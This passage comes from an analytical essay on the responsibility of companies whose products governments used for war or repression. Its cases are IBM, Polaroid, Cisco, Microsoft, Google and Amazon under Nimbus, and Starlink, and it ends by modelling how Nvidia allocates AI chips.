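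Japan also had a naval reason to attack early. Its navy had about 70 percent of the US Navy's tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to 30 percent by 1944 as new American ships came into service. Japan had moved into southern Indochina before the freeze, so selling it oil had not stopped its expansion. Defenders of the embargo can also argue that any oil sold that autumn might have fuelled the fleet that attacked.

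These points make it doubtful that continued sales would have prevented the war, but they do not show that the embargo delayed it. Suzuki's and Tojo's remarks suggest that the embargo led Japan to decide on war sooner. They made these remarks in closed, decision-making meetings, which makes them better evidence of motive than public speeches would be. Washington had been selling oil to gain time, and American forces were growing faster than Japan's, so by the US government's reasoning this was a poor result. Even a year's delay would probably have helped the United States more than a few more shiploads of oil would have helped Japan.

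The terms for restoring trade made it harder for Japan to give in. The United States wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders feared that if they agreed, they would still depend on American oil and Washington could demand more. The same danger arises whenever a government refuses a rival something it badly needs, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips for China. The danger was especially great in 1941 because Japan could seize a substitute, the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, which the Netherlands, under German occupation, could do little to defend.

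## Data equipment sold to police states: IBM, Polaroid and Cisco

Data equipment can strengthen a government against its own people, whereas guns and oil strengthen armies against other armies. Police who want to arrest, expel or restrict the members of a group must first know who they are and where they live. IBM, Polaroid and Cisco made equipment that governments used, or allegedly used, to identify and locate such people. None of the companies made the arrests, but they differed in how closely they tailored their products to this use.

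### Punched cards and IBM's German subsidiary

In the 1880s Herman Hollerith, who had worked for the US Census Bureau, invented a machine that counted people with punched cards. A clerk made one card for each person, and the position of each hole recorded an answer, such as the person's sex, occupation or birthplace. When electrical contacts met through a hole, the machine advanced a counter or sent the card to a particular bin. An operator could find the Jewish tailors in one district by sorting all the cards by religion, then the Jewish pile by occupation, then the tailors by district. The last pile gave only a count unless the cards carried names, or numbers that matched a paper file, in which case it could be used as a list of people to arrest.

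In 1910, Hollerith licensed a German company, Dehomag, to build, lease and operate his machines, according to Times Higher Education. IBM, the successor to Hollerith's company, took control of Dehomag after the First World War. Nazi Germany leased several thousand machines from Dehomag, according to the summary of Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) in The Christian Science Monitor's *An eager vendor in deadly computations*.

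Dehomag leased its machines, so it stayed involved for as long as a customer used them. The customer paid rent and relied on Dehomag for maintenance. It also needed a steady supply of cards, because each card could be punched only once. Cards mattered so much to IBM that it required customers who leased its machines in America to use IBM cards, until the US Supreme Court struck down that term in 1936. Dehomag could in principle refuse to renew a lease, send a technician or deliver more cards, and the machines were useless without cards. A company that had sold its machines outright could have refused only spare parts and future orders.

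The arrangement also gave Dehomag chances to learn what its customers were doing, because someone had to decide what each column of a card would record. JNS's *IBM and the Holocaust* claims that IBM designed cards for thousands of Nazi purposes, always starting from a handwritten mock-up. The examples it shows concern slave labour. Black argues that IBM's New York headquarters understood these uses in detail.

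IBM would have found it hard to cut off the German government. Dehomag's factory, staff and machines were in Germany, where the government could seize them. After Germany and the United States went to war in December 1941, a German custodian took charge of Dehomag. IBM's best chance to pull out therefore came before the war, when its head, Thomas Watson, was on good terms with the regime. He accepted a medal from Hitler's government in 1937 and returned it in 1940.

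### Whether the machines identified victims

Black claims that punched cards made the Holocaust much faster and deadlier. The Nazis used punched-card machines for censuses in 1933 and 1939, and he argues that this let them quickly find the Jews they meant to deport. The reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (2001) pointed out that the German historians Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth had documented the issue in 1984. According to the Jewish Policy Center's summary of Black's book, a statistics office for occupied Poland was open by April 1940 and had the Polish population on cards by November 1941. Black also found that nearly all the concentration camps had Hollerith machines or sorting operations, which the SS used to manage slave labour.

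Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Christopher Simpson thought Black had established "beyond dispute" that the machines significantly advanced the killing, according to *Reviews*, a page on the book's own website. Times Higher Education's reviewer accused Black of "backshadowing", or judging people in the past as if they should have known what was coming. This criticism concerns what IBM knew, not what the machines did, and it is stronger for 1933 than for 1940, when Germany's persecution of Jews was widely known.

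The evidence that IBM's machines helped run the camps is stronger than the evidence that they helped find the victims. German police could also find Jews through compulsory address registration, the membership lists of Jewish communities, and the identity cards marked with a J that Jews had to carry from 1939. About half of the murdered Jews came from Poland, where the Germans had sealed the Warsaw and Łódź ghettos a year or more before the census cards were complete. Machines that managed trains and prisoners' labour could still have helped the killing without producing a list of names.

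Black compares the Netherlands and France under German occupation. In the Netherlands, which had many Hollerith machines and bought 132 million cards from IBM, the Germans deported and murdered 73 percent of the Jews. In France, where an official named René Carmille sabotaged the punched-card system, about 25 percent died. Black holds IBM morally responsible for the difference.

The Netherlands and France differed in too many other ways to support this conclusion. Dutch towns already had paper registers that recorded each resident's address and religion, while the French census had not asked about religion since the 1870s. German civilians with close ties to the SS governed the Netherlands, but France kept its own government, and German troops did not occupy most of the south until November 1942. Jews in France also had more room to hide and could try to cross into Spain or Switzerland.

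The police could also use a register without machines. In the autumn of 1940 the Paris police registered about 150,000 Jews in an ordinary card index, which they later used for mass arrests. The number of cards sold in the Netherlands is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes to about 15 per inhabitant, so businesses and ordinary government offices must have used most of them. The machines may have saved the Dutch authorities time, but Black's comparison cannot show how much of the 48-point difference they caused.

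### IBM and South Africa's population register

Under apartheid, a person's official race determined where they could live and work and whether they could vote. A 1950 law created a national population register that recorded everyone's race. IBM supplied computers for the part that covered white people, Asians and the mixed-race people whom the government classed as Coloured. Black South Africans had to carry passbooks, which police used to control where they lived and travelled. IBM bid to computerise the passbooks, but the British company ICL won the contract, according to victims of apartheid who later sued IBM.

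The same lawsuit concerned Bophuthatswana, one of the territories that the government set aside for particular ethnic groups. The government could strip black people of their South African nationality by assigning them to these territories. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM designed the machine and software for Bophuthatswana's identity documents in the United States, then transferred the system to the territory's government.

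In February 1978 the United States banned exports of all American goods, not only weapons, to South Africa's police and military. The ban applied only to those customers, so it did not cover the civilian department that ran the population register. In 1985 Washington extended the ban on computer sales to the civilian agencies that administered apartheid.

IBM announced in 1986 that it would sell its South African subsidiary. The new owner continued to sell and service IBM equipment, so IBM's departure did little to reduce the supply.

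### Polaroid's film for passbooks

Polaroid's ID-2 system took instant photographs for identity documents. In 1970 two black employees in Massachusetts, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, discovered that the South African government was using Polaroid's products for passbook photographs. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and demanded that the company stop all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended (African Activist Archive, *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*).

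Polaroid at first denied the charge. Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* quotes a memorandum in which the company said there was "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government was using the system for apartheid. Polaroid added that it had sold the system in South Africa only to an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, for resale to customers such as industrial employers. Polaroid therefore relied on the distributor to know who the final users were.

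That October more than 200 people, mostly employees, rallied against the sales. Two weeks later Polaroid announced that it would stop selling products that South Africa might use directly or indirectly for apartheid, as The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970) reported. The workers still wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa and called for an international boycott.

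Jones writes in *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* that Polaroid sent four men to South Africa to investigate. This led to the "Polaroid Experiment", a one-year programme to improve pay and conditions for black workers at Frank & Hirsch, its distributor there. Polaroid also banned all sales to the South African government, including its police and military, but kept supplying Frank & Hirsch. It fired Hunter and Williams, though it maintained that Williams had resigned.

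Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* called Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government a ruse, because the company's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, could still get the products. In 1977 it came out that Frank & Hirsch had been selling Polaroid film to the government for passbooks, in breach of the ban. Polaroid then dropped the distributor and ended all direct sales to South Africa.

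The ban failed because Polaroid could choose only the first buyer. Once Frank & Hirsch had the film, Polaroid could do little except threaten to cut off supplies, and that threat was useless while Polaroid did not know about the banned sales. A seller of AI chips has the same difficulty when a customer resells them.

Polaroid's withdrawal probably changed little for the people who carried passbooks. Passes existed before instant film, and other companies' film could produce the same photographs more slowly. The pass laws stayed in force until 1986.

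The campaign may have cost Polaroid more than the withdrawal cost the South African government. The Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1971) claimed in a press release that the company lost $15 million in sales in the year after the boycott began. But the American economy was just recovering from a recession, so the boycott may account for only part of the loss.

### Standard and customised equipment in China's Golden Shield

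In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party began a campaign to suppress Falun Gong, a religious movement with an estimated 70 to 100 million followers. The police wanted an internet surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to identify followers from what they did online. In 2011 members of Falun Gong sued Cisco, a California company that makes networking equipment. Thirteen of the plaintiffs were Chinese and one was a US citizen. They alleged that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield and that Chinese authorities had used it to find and detain them or their relatives.

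Cisco's supporters accept that it sold networking hardware and software to Chinese police. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, says the sales were lawful and that Commerce Department rules permitted them. Standard networking equipment carries any kind of traffic, and a bank or a university might buy the same models.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the plaintiffs' claims in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023). They alleged that Chinese police selected Cisco in 2001 to submit the overall design for a national security network. Cisco's engineers in California then allegedly studied how Falun Gong members used the internet and turned the patterns into "signatures" that software could recognise. The engineers allegedly linked these signatures to databases on members' families, contacts and past interrogations, which police across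 China could search. The complaint also alleged that Cisco regularly updated the signatures, trained officers to use the system, and advertised its services in China as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong.

The plaintiffs have not proved any of this. When an American court decides whether a case can proceed, it assumes the complaint's factual claims are true, and this case never got past that stage.

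If Cisco sold only standard equipment, China could probably have bought something similar from a competitor, and Cisco had no need to learn about Falun Gong. But Falun Gong signatures have only one use, and whoever writes them must know whom they are meant to find. Customised equipment may also be harder to replace. The plaintiffs alleged that China lacked the technology to build the system itself at the time, and the Ninth Circuit thought this made Cisco's alleged help more significant.

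Many products fall between the two. Dehomag's sorting machines were standard, but its customers needed cards laid out for their own purposes. A supplier could truthfully say it sold every customer the same machine, even while its staff helped one customer record people's race.

Cisco argued that it could not have substantially assisted any crime, because police could use its tools lawfully. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and cited a trial held after the Second World War. In that trial, a British tribunal convicted two men whose company sold the SS Zyklon B, a delousing agent, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. Another tribunal acquitted men accused of selling poisonous gas to German security forces, because the evidence did not show that they knew how their customers would use it.

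### The Supreme Court's ruling in Cisco v. Doe

The plaintiffs relied on two American laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law, but does not specify which ones. In 2004 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had three in mind: attacks on ambassadors, violations of safe conduct, and piracy. The Court left judges a narrow power to recognise others. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows victims to seek damages from an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. One plaintiff used it to sue two Cisco executives.

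The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both laws on 23 June 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) held that judges may not add any claims under the 1789 statute to the original three. Since the plaintiffs could not sue anyone under that statute for torture or forced labour, they could not sue Cisco for assisting. Barrett reasoned that such cases nearly always involve foreign policy, which belongs to the president and Congress, and that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to create new rights to sue.

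On the 1991 law, Barrett reasoned that Congress knows how to make people liable for aiding and abetting when it wants to, and that this law never mentions it. She read "subject" someone to torture to require a more direct connection with the victim than many kinds of assistance have. The vote was 6–3 on the older law and 8–1 on the 1991 law, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026).

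In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it. She thought courts should consider the risks to foreign policy case by case. She considered them small here because Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. China was not a defendant and had not filed an objection, though it had in an earlier lawsuit. She also doubted that the statute was overburdening the courts, since people had filed only about 300 such suits by 2022, of which 52 had succeeded.

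Sotomayor's argument about the number of cases is stronger than the majority's. The majority has a point about foreign policy, because the plaintiffs could not have won unless an American court found that Chinese officials had broken international law. But the ruling also ends cases in which the foreign government would welcome a trial. Sotomayor gave the example of the Philippines, which had urged American courts to hear a suit against the estate of its former ruler Ferdinand Marcos.

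The Court did not decide whether Cisco had built what the plaintiffs described. The ruling nevertheless gives companies broad protection, because almost all the claims against them under the 1789 statute alleged aiding and abetting, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). Victims can still use the 1991 law to sue individuals who commit or order torture, but this will rarely help them against a supplier.

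Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, sees growing opportunities to sue companies in state courts and abroad. Congress could also pass a law that makes suppliers liable, and the government can still punish exports that break its licensing rules. But victims cannot bring export cases themselves, and the government cannot use those rules to punish sales that they permitted. Cisco's supporters say the rules permitted its sales.

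The ruling may also reduce settlements by weakening plaintiffs' claims, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026). Few plaintiffs had won at trial, but some companies had paid millions of dollars to end a case.

### Knowledge and purpose in the case against IBM and Ford

Lower courts had disagreed on whether a supplier is liable for knowingly assisting a crime or must also have intended to assist it. The Supreme Court's ruling did not settle the question.

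In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015), the Second Circuit appeals court held that a company is liable for aiding a crime only if it acted with the purpose of helping to commit it. Victims of apartheid had sued Ford over specialised vehicles for South Africa's security forces, and IBM over its identity systems. Most of their claims failed because the conduct took place in South Africa, through local subsidiaries. The claim over IBM's losing bid to supply the passbooks failed because the bid did not help anyone commit a crime.

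The claim about Bophuthatswana's identity documents came closest to succeeding, because IBM had allegedly designed that system in the United States. The Second Circuit accepted that such documents were essential to racial separation. But it found that the complaint showed, at most, that IBM knew its work might help the government enforce apartheid, which was not enough. The judges did not believe that IBM had meant to take away people's nationality by building a system "to collect innocuous population data".

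Whether population data are harmless depends on how a government uses them. A record of someone's ethnic group is harmless in many countries, but in South Africa a person could lose their nationality because of it. The trial judge gave this more weight in an earlier ruling in the same litigation, letting the claims against IBM go ahead in 2009. The judge noted that officials had allegedly used IBM's equipment to produce the records they needed to strip people of their nationality.

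The victims' petition to the Supreme Court argued that the Second Circuit had created the purpose requirement itself and that the victims had no other court to turn to (International Human Rights Clinic, 2022). The EFF, a digital rights group, also criticised the requirement.

In the Cisco case, the Ninth Circuit decided that knowledge was enough for aiding and abetting liability. It relied on the trials after the Second World War and on later international tribunals, most of which had applied that standard. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court requires purpose, but the judges regarded that requirement as a political compromise that was not meant to restate existing law.

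Whether liability requires knowledge or purpose matters most for a supplier like IBM in South Africa, which might know of the abuse but want only the revenue. A company that advertised its products for use against a religious group, as Cisco allegedly did, would find it harder to deny that it intended to assist the abuse.

### How liability affects what a supplier tries to learn

A rule that holds suppliers liable only for abuses they knew about can discourage them from investigating. Suppose a company earns $10 million from a contract with a police force and could find out how the police use its equipment for $100,000. If it investigates and discovers torture, it has to give up the contract or risk paying damages. If it doesn't investigate, it keeps the contract and can say that it did not know, as the acquitted gas sellers did. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but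 the victims would have to prove that it was deliberate.

The purpose standard makes it safer for a company to ask how the police use its equipment. If it learns that they torture people, it can keep supplying them without becoming liable, as long as it does not intend to help with the torture. But the company has little reason to pay for an investigation, because the findings would not affect its liability.

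The Supreme Court's ruling has a similar effect. Companies can no longer be held liable in federal court under these two laws for aiding and abetting abuses abroad, whatever they learn about those abuses. This could make some more willing to investigate how their products are used, but investigating doesn't help them in court. Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, expects that some companies will now seek profit from violating human rights abroad. It is too early to know whether he is right.

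The ruling probably matters most for customised equipment. Under the knowledge standard, a seller of standard routers could often avoid liability by staying ignorant of how they were used, but a company that wrote software to recognise one religious group could not. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gave that company a reason to turn down the work or sell only its standard products. Much of that threat is now gone for American companies that supply foreign governments.

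Companies may still worry about their employees, customers and reputations. Polaroid acted in 1970 after its own workers protested, and again in 1977 after the distributor's sales became public. In 2025 press reports led Microsoft to cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit. Such pressure works only if someone discovers and publicizes the abuse, which is difficult when the customer is a secretive police force.

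A legal duty to investigate customers, such as a know-your-customer requirement, penalises companies that fail to do so. If skipping the $100,000 investigation could lead to more than $100,000 in fines, even a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to investigate.

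## Suppliers that can switch a customer off: Microsoft in Israel and Starlink in Ukraine

A company that rents out computing or an internet connection can cut off an existing customer, whereas Polaroid could not take back film it had sold. Whether the company does depends on what it knows about the customer and what it promised in the contract.

### The phone calls stored in Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to America's National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

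+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and that the company's engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit had kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers, and Azure allowed it to keep the calls of millions. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

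Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so they had few ways to check this power.

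The army could probably have built the archive without Microsoft, though more slowly and with more difficulty. Sources told +972 Magazine that the material was too large for military servers alone, but one said that buying more servers would have cost much less than using Azure. All 11,500 terabytes would fit on about 600 ordinary 20-terabyte hard drives, before backups. The software and engineers needed to transcribe and search so many calls would have been harder to replace than the storage.

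Microsoft said that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source doubted that the company's Israeli subsidiary was unaware, as its managers had heard that the unit was running out of storage space and that the files were audio. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, but the company's own findings soon made that denial hard to believe.

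### What Microsoft could learn without reading the data

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military, interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. That May, it said it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. That limit does not explain why it missed the phone calls, which were on Microsoft's own servers.

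On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the method in a message to employees on 25 September, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also wrote that it does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

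These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services used by one unit. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

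Microsoft cannot tell from a storage bill whether a customer is storing recorded phone calls or an army's payroll. Emails between its engineers and the unit might show this, but someone has to know which emails to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft found nothing wrong in May, though many of the relevant business records must already have existed. The difference by August was that reporters had made precise allegations.

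A company that investigates this way will mostly find abuses that someone has already leaked. Microsoft could find more by reading customers' files, but it promises all its customers privacy, and hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties rely on that promise. If Microsoft routinely inspected what its customers stored, governments could also demand what it learned.

Some of the gap may have been inside Microsoft, which also investigated whether employees in Israel had fully informed its leadership about how the unit used Azure, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. Alon Haimovich, the head of the subsidiary, left in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), several other managers reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily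 took over running the subsidiary.

Microsoft's final account, from June 2026, does not mention these departures. In it, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft is also reconsidering how it manages government security clearances outside the United States. This could matter a great deal, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a project is for but be unable to tell headquarters.

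### What the cut-off changed

Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, Azure, and AI services such as translation, and it helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. In a letter published in October 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

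Unit 8200 may have moved the archive before Microsoft acted. According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, the unit took the data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the report. CBS News noted that neither the Israeli military nor Amazon had answered the Guardian's questions about the planned move.

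An Israeli official told CNN that Microsoft's decision had not harmed the army's operational capabilities, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. An official would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the claim is plausible if the unit had kept its data and could use another cloud.

Microsoft has since lost business to competitors. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the defence ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends in late 2026. The ministry's IT units have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft may be left supplying mainly desktop software.

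### The Nimbus contract

Amazon and Google have much less freedom than Microsoft to stop serving Israel. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israeli government agencies, security services and military units. Israeli officials wrote the contract to prevent the companies from cutting off service. Leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, described in The Wire, show that the officials feared a court order or pressure from employees and shareholders might one day lead the companies to do so.

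The contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they do, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. When reporters asked whether the companies could shut down services, Zviel Ganz of the Finance Ministry's legal department replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Communications Today reported that he also said the companies could not deny service to particular government bodies, which would rule out a selective cut-off like Microsoft's.

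Another reported term is meant to alert Israel when its data is secretly handed to a foreign country. American law lets investigators demand data that a US cloud provider holds abroad, and a court may forbid the provider from telling the customer. If this happens, Google or Amazon must secretly signal which country received the data by paying Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company believes it cannot reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that Israel's demands on the companies might conflict with US law.

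Google said it was false to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity, and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its duty to keep court orders confidential, and that it could not see its customers' workloads. The Finance Ministry denied compelling companies to break the law but would not discuss the contract's private terms. None of the three directly denied that the contract limits the companies' right to suspend service.

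The Intercept (2024) found from contract documents and an internal email that Nimbus has its own "adjusted" terms, which Google and the Israeli government drafted together, although Google has maintained that the Israeli ministries using its cloud agree to its terms of service. Google also knew before it signed that it could not control what Israel and its military did with the technology, according to a confidential company report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google therefore lacked control partly because Israel had paid it and another cloud provider to give up the right, which providers normally have, to enforce their own rules.

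Their willingness to accept these terms was reportedly one reason they beat Microsoft to the contract. It also gave Unit 8200 other suppliers to turn to when Microsoft closed its account. If large customers prefer suppliers that promise never to cut them off, competition will favour the suppliers that can do the least to stop abuse.

Israel understandably wanted some protection, since a government that keeps its tax records and hospital systems in a foreign company's cloud would be reckless to let the company switch them off whenever its shareholders complained. But a narrower contract could protect these services and still let the provider suspend a military unit that uses its cloud for mass surveillance. The Nimbus contract reportedly makes no such distinction. EFF has asked Google and Amazon to commit to suspending services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm to human rights,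 which they apparently could not do in Israel without breaking the contract.

### Starlink's coverage over Crimea and Kherson

Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows why a customer might want such protection. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked for the service, and SpaceX activated it within hours. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to share drone video, direct artillery and talk to headquarters. SpaceX can remotely change which areas its satellites serve and which terminals may connect. It doesn't need access to soldiers' messages to do this, because a terminal's location is usually enough.

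In 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally described Musk ordering engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, which left the drones to drift ashore. Musk denied turning anything off. He said Starlink had never been active there and he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage extended to Crimea.

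The correction matters because refusing to extend a service is different from withdrawing one that soldiers rely on. Musk pointed out that US sanctions restricted service in Crimea, and said he would have obeyed an order from the president to turn it on. But even in Isaacson's corrected account, a businessman decided whether an attack on an enemy fleet could go ahead, partly from his own judgement of the risk of nuclear war. He may have judged that risk correctly. Ukrainian officials replied that ships he had spared later fired missiles at their cities.

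The Kherson episode would be more serious if the reports are true. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including areas around Kherson where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service. Soldiers lost contact with one another and with their drones, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for the failure of an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine recaptured the town that November.

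SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong. Months before it appeared, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with Ukrainian policy. Newspaper reports of Starlink failures at the front in October 2022 support the claim that outages occurred. At the time, though, some Ukrainians thought SpaceX was trying to stop Russian troops from using the service in newly recaptured areas. The claim that Musk personally ordered the shut-off rests on Reuters' anonymous sources.

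### The list of approved terminals

By then both armies were using Starlink. SpaceX said it did not sell to Russia, but Russian units obtained terminals through intermediaries and by January 2026 were attaching them to attack drones. SpaceX could not solve this by switching off service along the front line, because Ukrainian troops there needed it too.

In early February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a different method. SpaceX first limited how fast terminals could move while connected, which made them less useful on drones. Ukraine then required its soldiers, businesses and civilians to register their terminals, and SpaceX blocked those that were not on the approved list. Russian units soon reported losing their connections. Ukraine regained some ground that month, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the loss of Starlink had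 probably hurt the Russian defence.

The list gives Ukraine's government a formal say in who may connect on its territory. Under the new rule, Ukrainian commanders know in advance which terminals should work, whereas in 2022 they learned where coverage ended only when a connection failed. But Ukraine depends on SpaceX as much as before, because the company operates the satellites and could stop honouring the list.

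### Who restrains the supplier

The two cases support opposite conclusions about whether a supplier should be able to cut off a customer. A supplier without this power may end up serving an abuser, as Google and Amazon might under Nimbus. But the power may also let a supplier decide the outcome of a battle without any public authority to do so. It is hard to get the benefit without the danger, because a cut-off hurts any customer without a substitute, whether or not that customer is an abuser. Microsoft's decision did little harm to the Israeli army because Amazon offered similar storage. Ukraine had no other satellite network with comparable capacity at the front, so a few hours without Starlink could matter.

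How a company decides to cut off a customer therefore matters, as well as whether it can. Microsoft had a published rule against mass surveillance, hired outside lawyers and heard the customer's side. It did not publish its evidence or let anyone independent make the decision, but its process was much more orderly than the one Reuters described at SpaceX. The disadvantage of such a process is that it gives a customer who learns of the investigation time to copy its data elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly did. A contract could let the provider freeze the disputed service at once, then require it to give reasons and hear an appeal within days. That would suit data storage better than battlefield communications, where even a short interruption may lead to deaths.

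Employees have some influence over these decisions. Protesters at Microsoft interrupted Nadella's speech at its annual conference in May 2025, and activists later occupied Smith's office. Sixty investors also demanded a review, but they held only $80 million in shares of a company worth trillions. Microsoft fired four employees over the protests and disabled the services a few weeks later. It credited the Guardian, not the protesters, so the protesters' effect is uncertain. Staff pressure also depends on what employees know and whom they want to help, and some of the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it.

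Courts can restrain a supplier from cutting a customer off or from continuing to serve it. A customer can sue a supplier that cuts it off in breach of contract, and Nimbus makes such a breach expensive. The customer's victims can try to sue the supplier for assisting it, although the Cisco ruling has closed the main federal route in America. Israel was more worried about European law. In 2022 its Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations could lead to orders restricting service to Israel. No such order led to Microsoft's decision, but European regulators had a possible reason to get involved because data was stored in the Netherlands and Ireland.

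Governments can restrain a supplier more strongly than anyone else can, since they can forbid a service or, in some circumstances, require it. They can also use the supplier's leverage for their own ends. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false. If the threat was made, the US government was using a wartime army's dependence on a private company to get better terms from an ally, and closer government control of SpaceX would have made the threat more credible.

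## Nvidia as seller, allocator and investor

Unlike SpaceX, which can switch off a Starlink terminal, Nvidia cannot switch off a chip it has delivered. It influences its customers before delivery, by deciding how many chips each one gets and at what price, and increasingly by helping them pay. If Nvidia could earn the most by supplying only one or two customers, it would have a financial incentive to concentrate AI in their hands. In economic theory, whether supplying so few customers is most profitable depends largely on how a supplier charges and what its customers know about each other's terms.

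### Why a supplier may want many buyers

Suppose one supplier makes every AI chip, at no cost, and sells to n identical companies that compete to sell AI services. Each chip produces one unit of service, and if the companies sell Q units in total, users pay P = 100 − Q per unit. The supplier charges every company the same wholesale price, w, per chip.

A company that buys q chips earns (100 − Q − w) × q. It keeps buying until the gain from one more chip no longer makes up for the lower price of all its services, which happens when q = 100 − Q − w. Since the companies are equal, Q = nq, and each buys (100 − w)/(n + 1) chips. The supplier therefore earns:

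*profit = w × n(100 − w)/(n + 1)*

The supplier's profit is largest when w is 50, whatever the number of buyers, n, and it then equals 2,500 × n/(n + 1). The supplier earns 1,250 with one buyer, 1,667 with two and 2,000 with four.

A single buyer is bad for the supplier because it adds a large mark-up. For example, it buys only 25 chips and charges users 75 each, although selling 50 chips at 50 each would bring in the most money overall. Competing buyers have to accept smaller mark-ups, so they sell more and need more chips. A supplier that charges one price would therefore want to help new AI companies get started.

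### How secret contracts reverse the result

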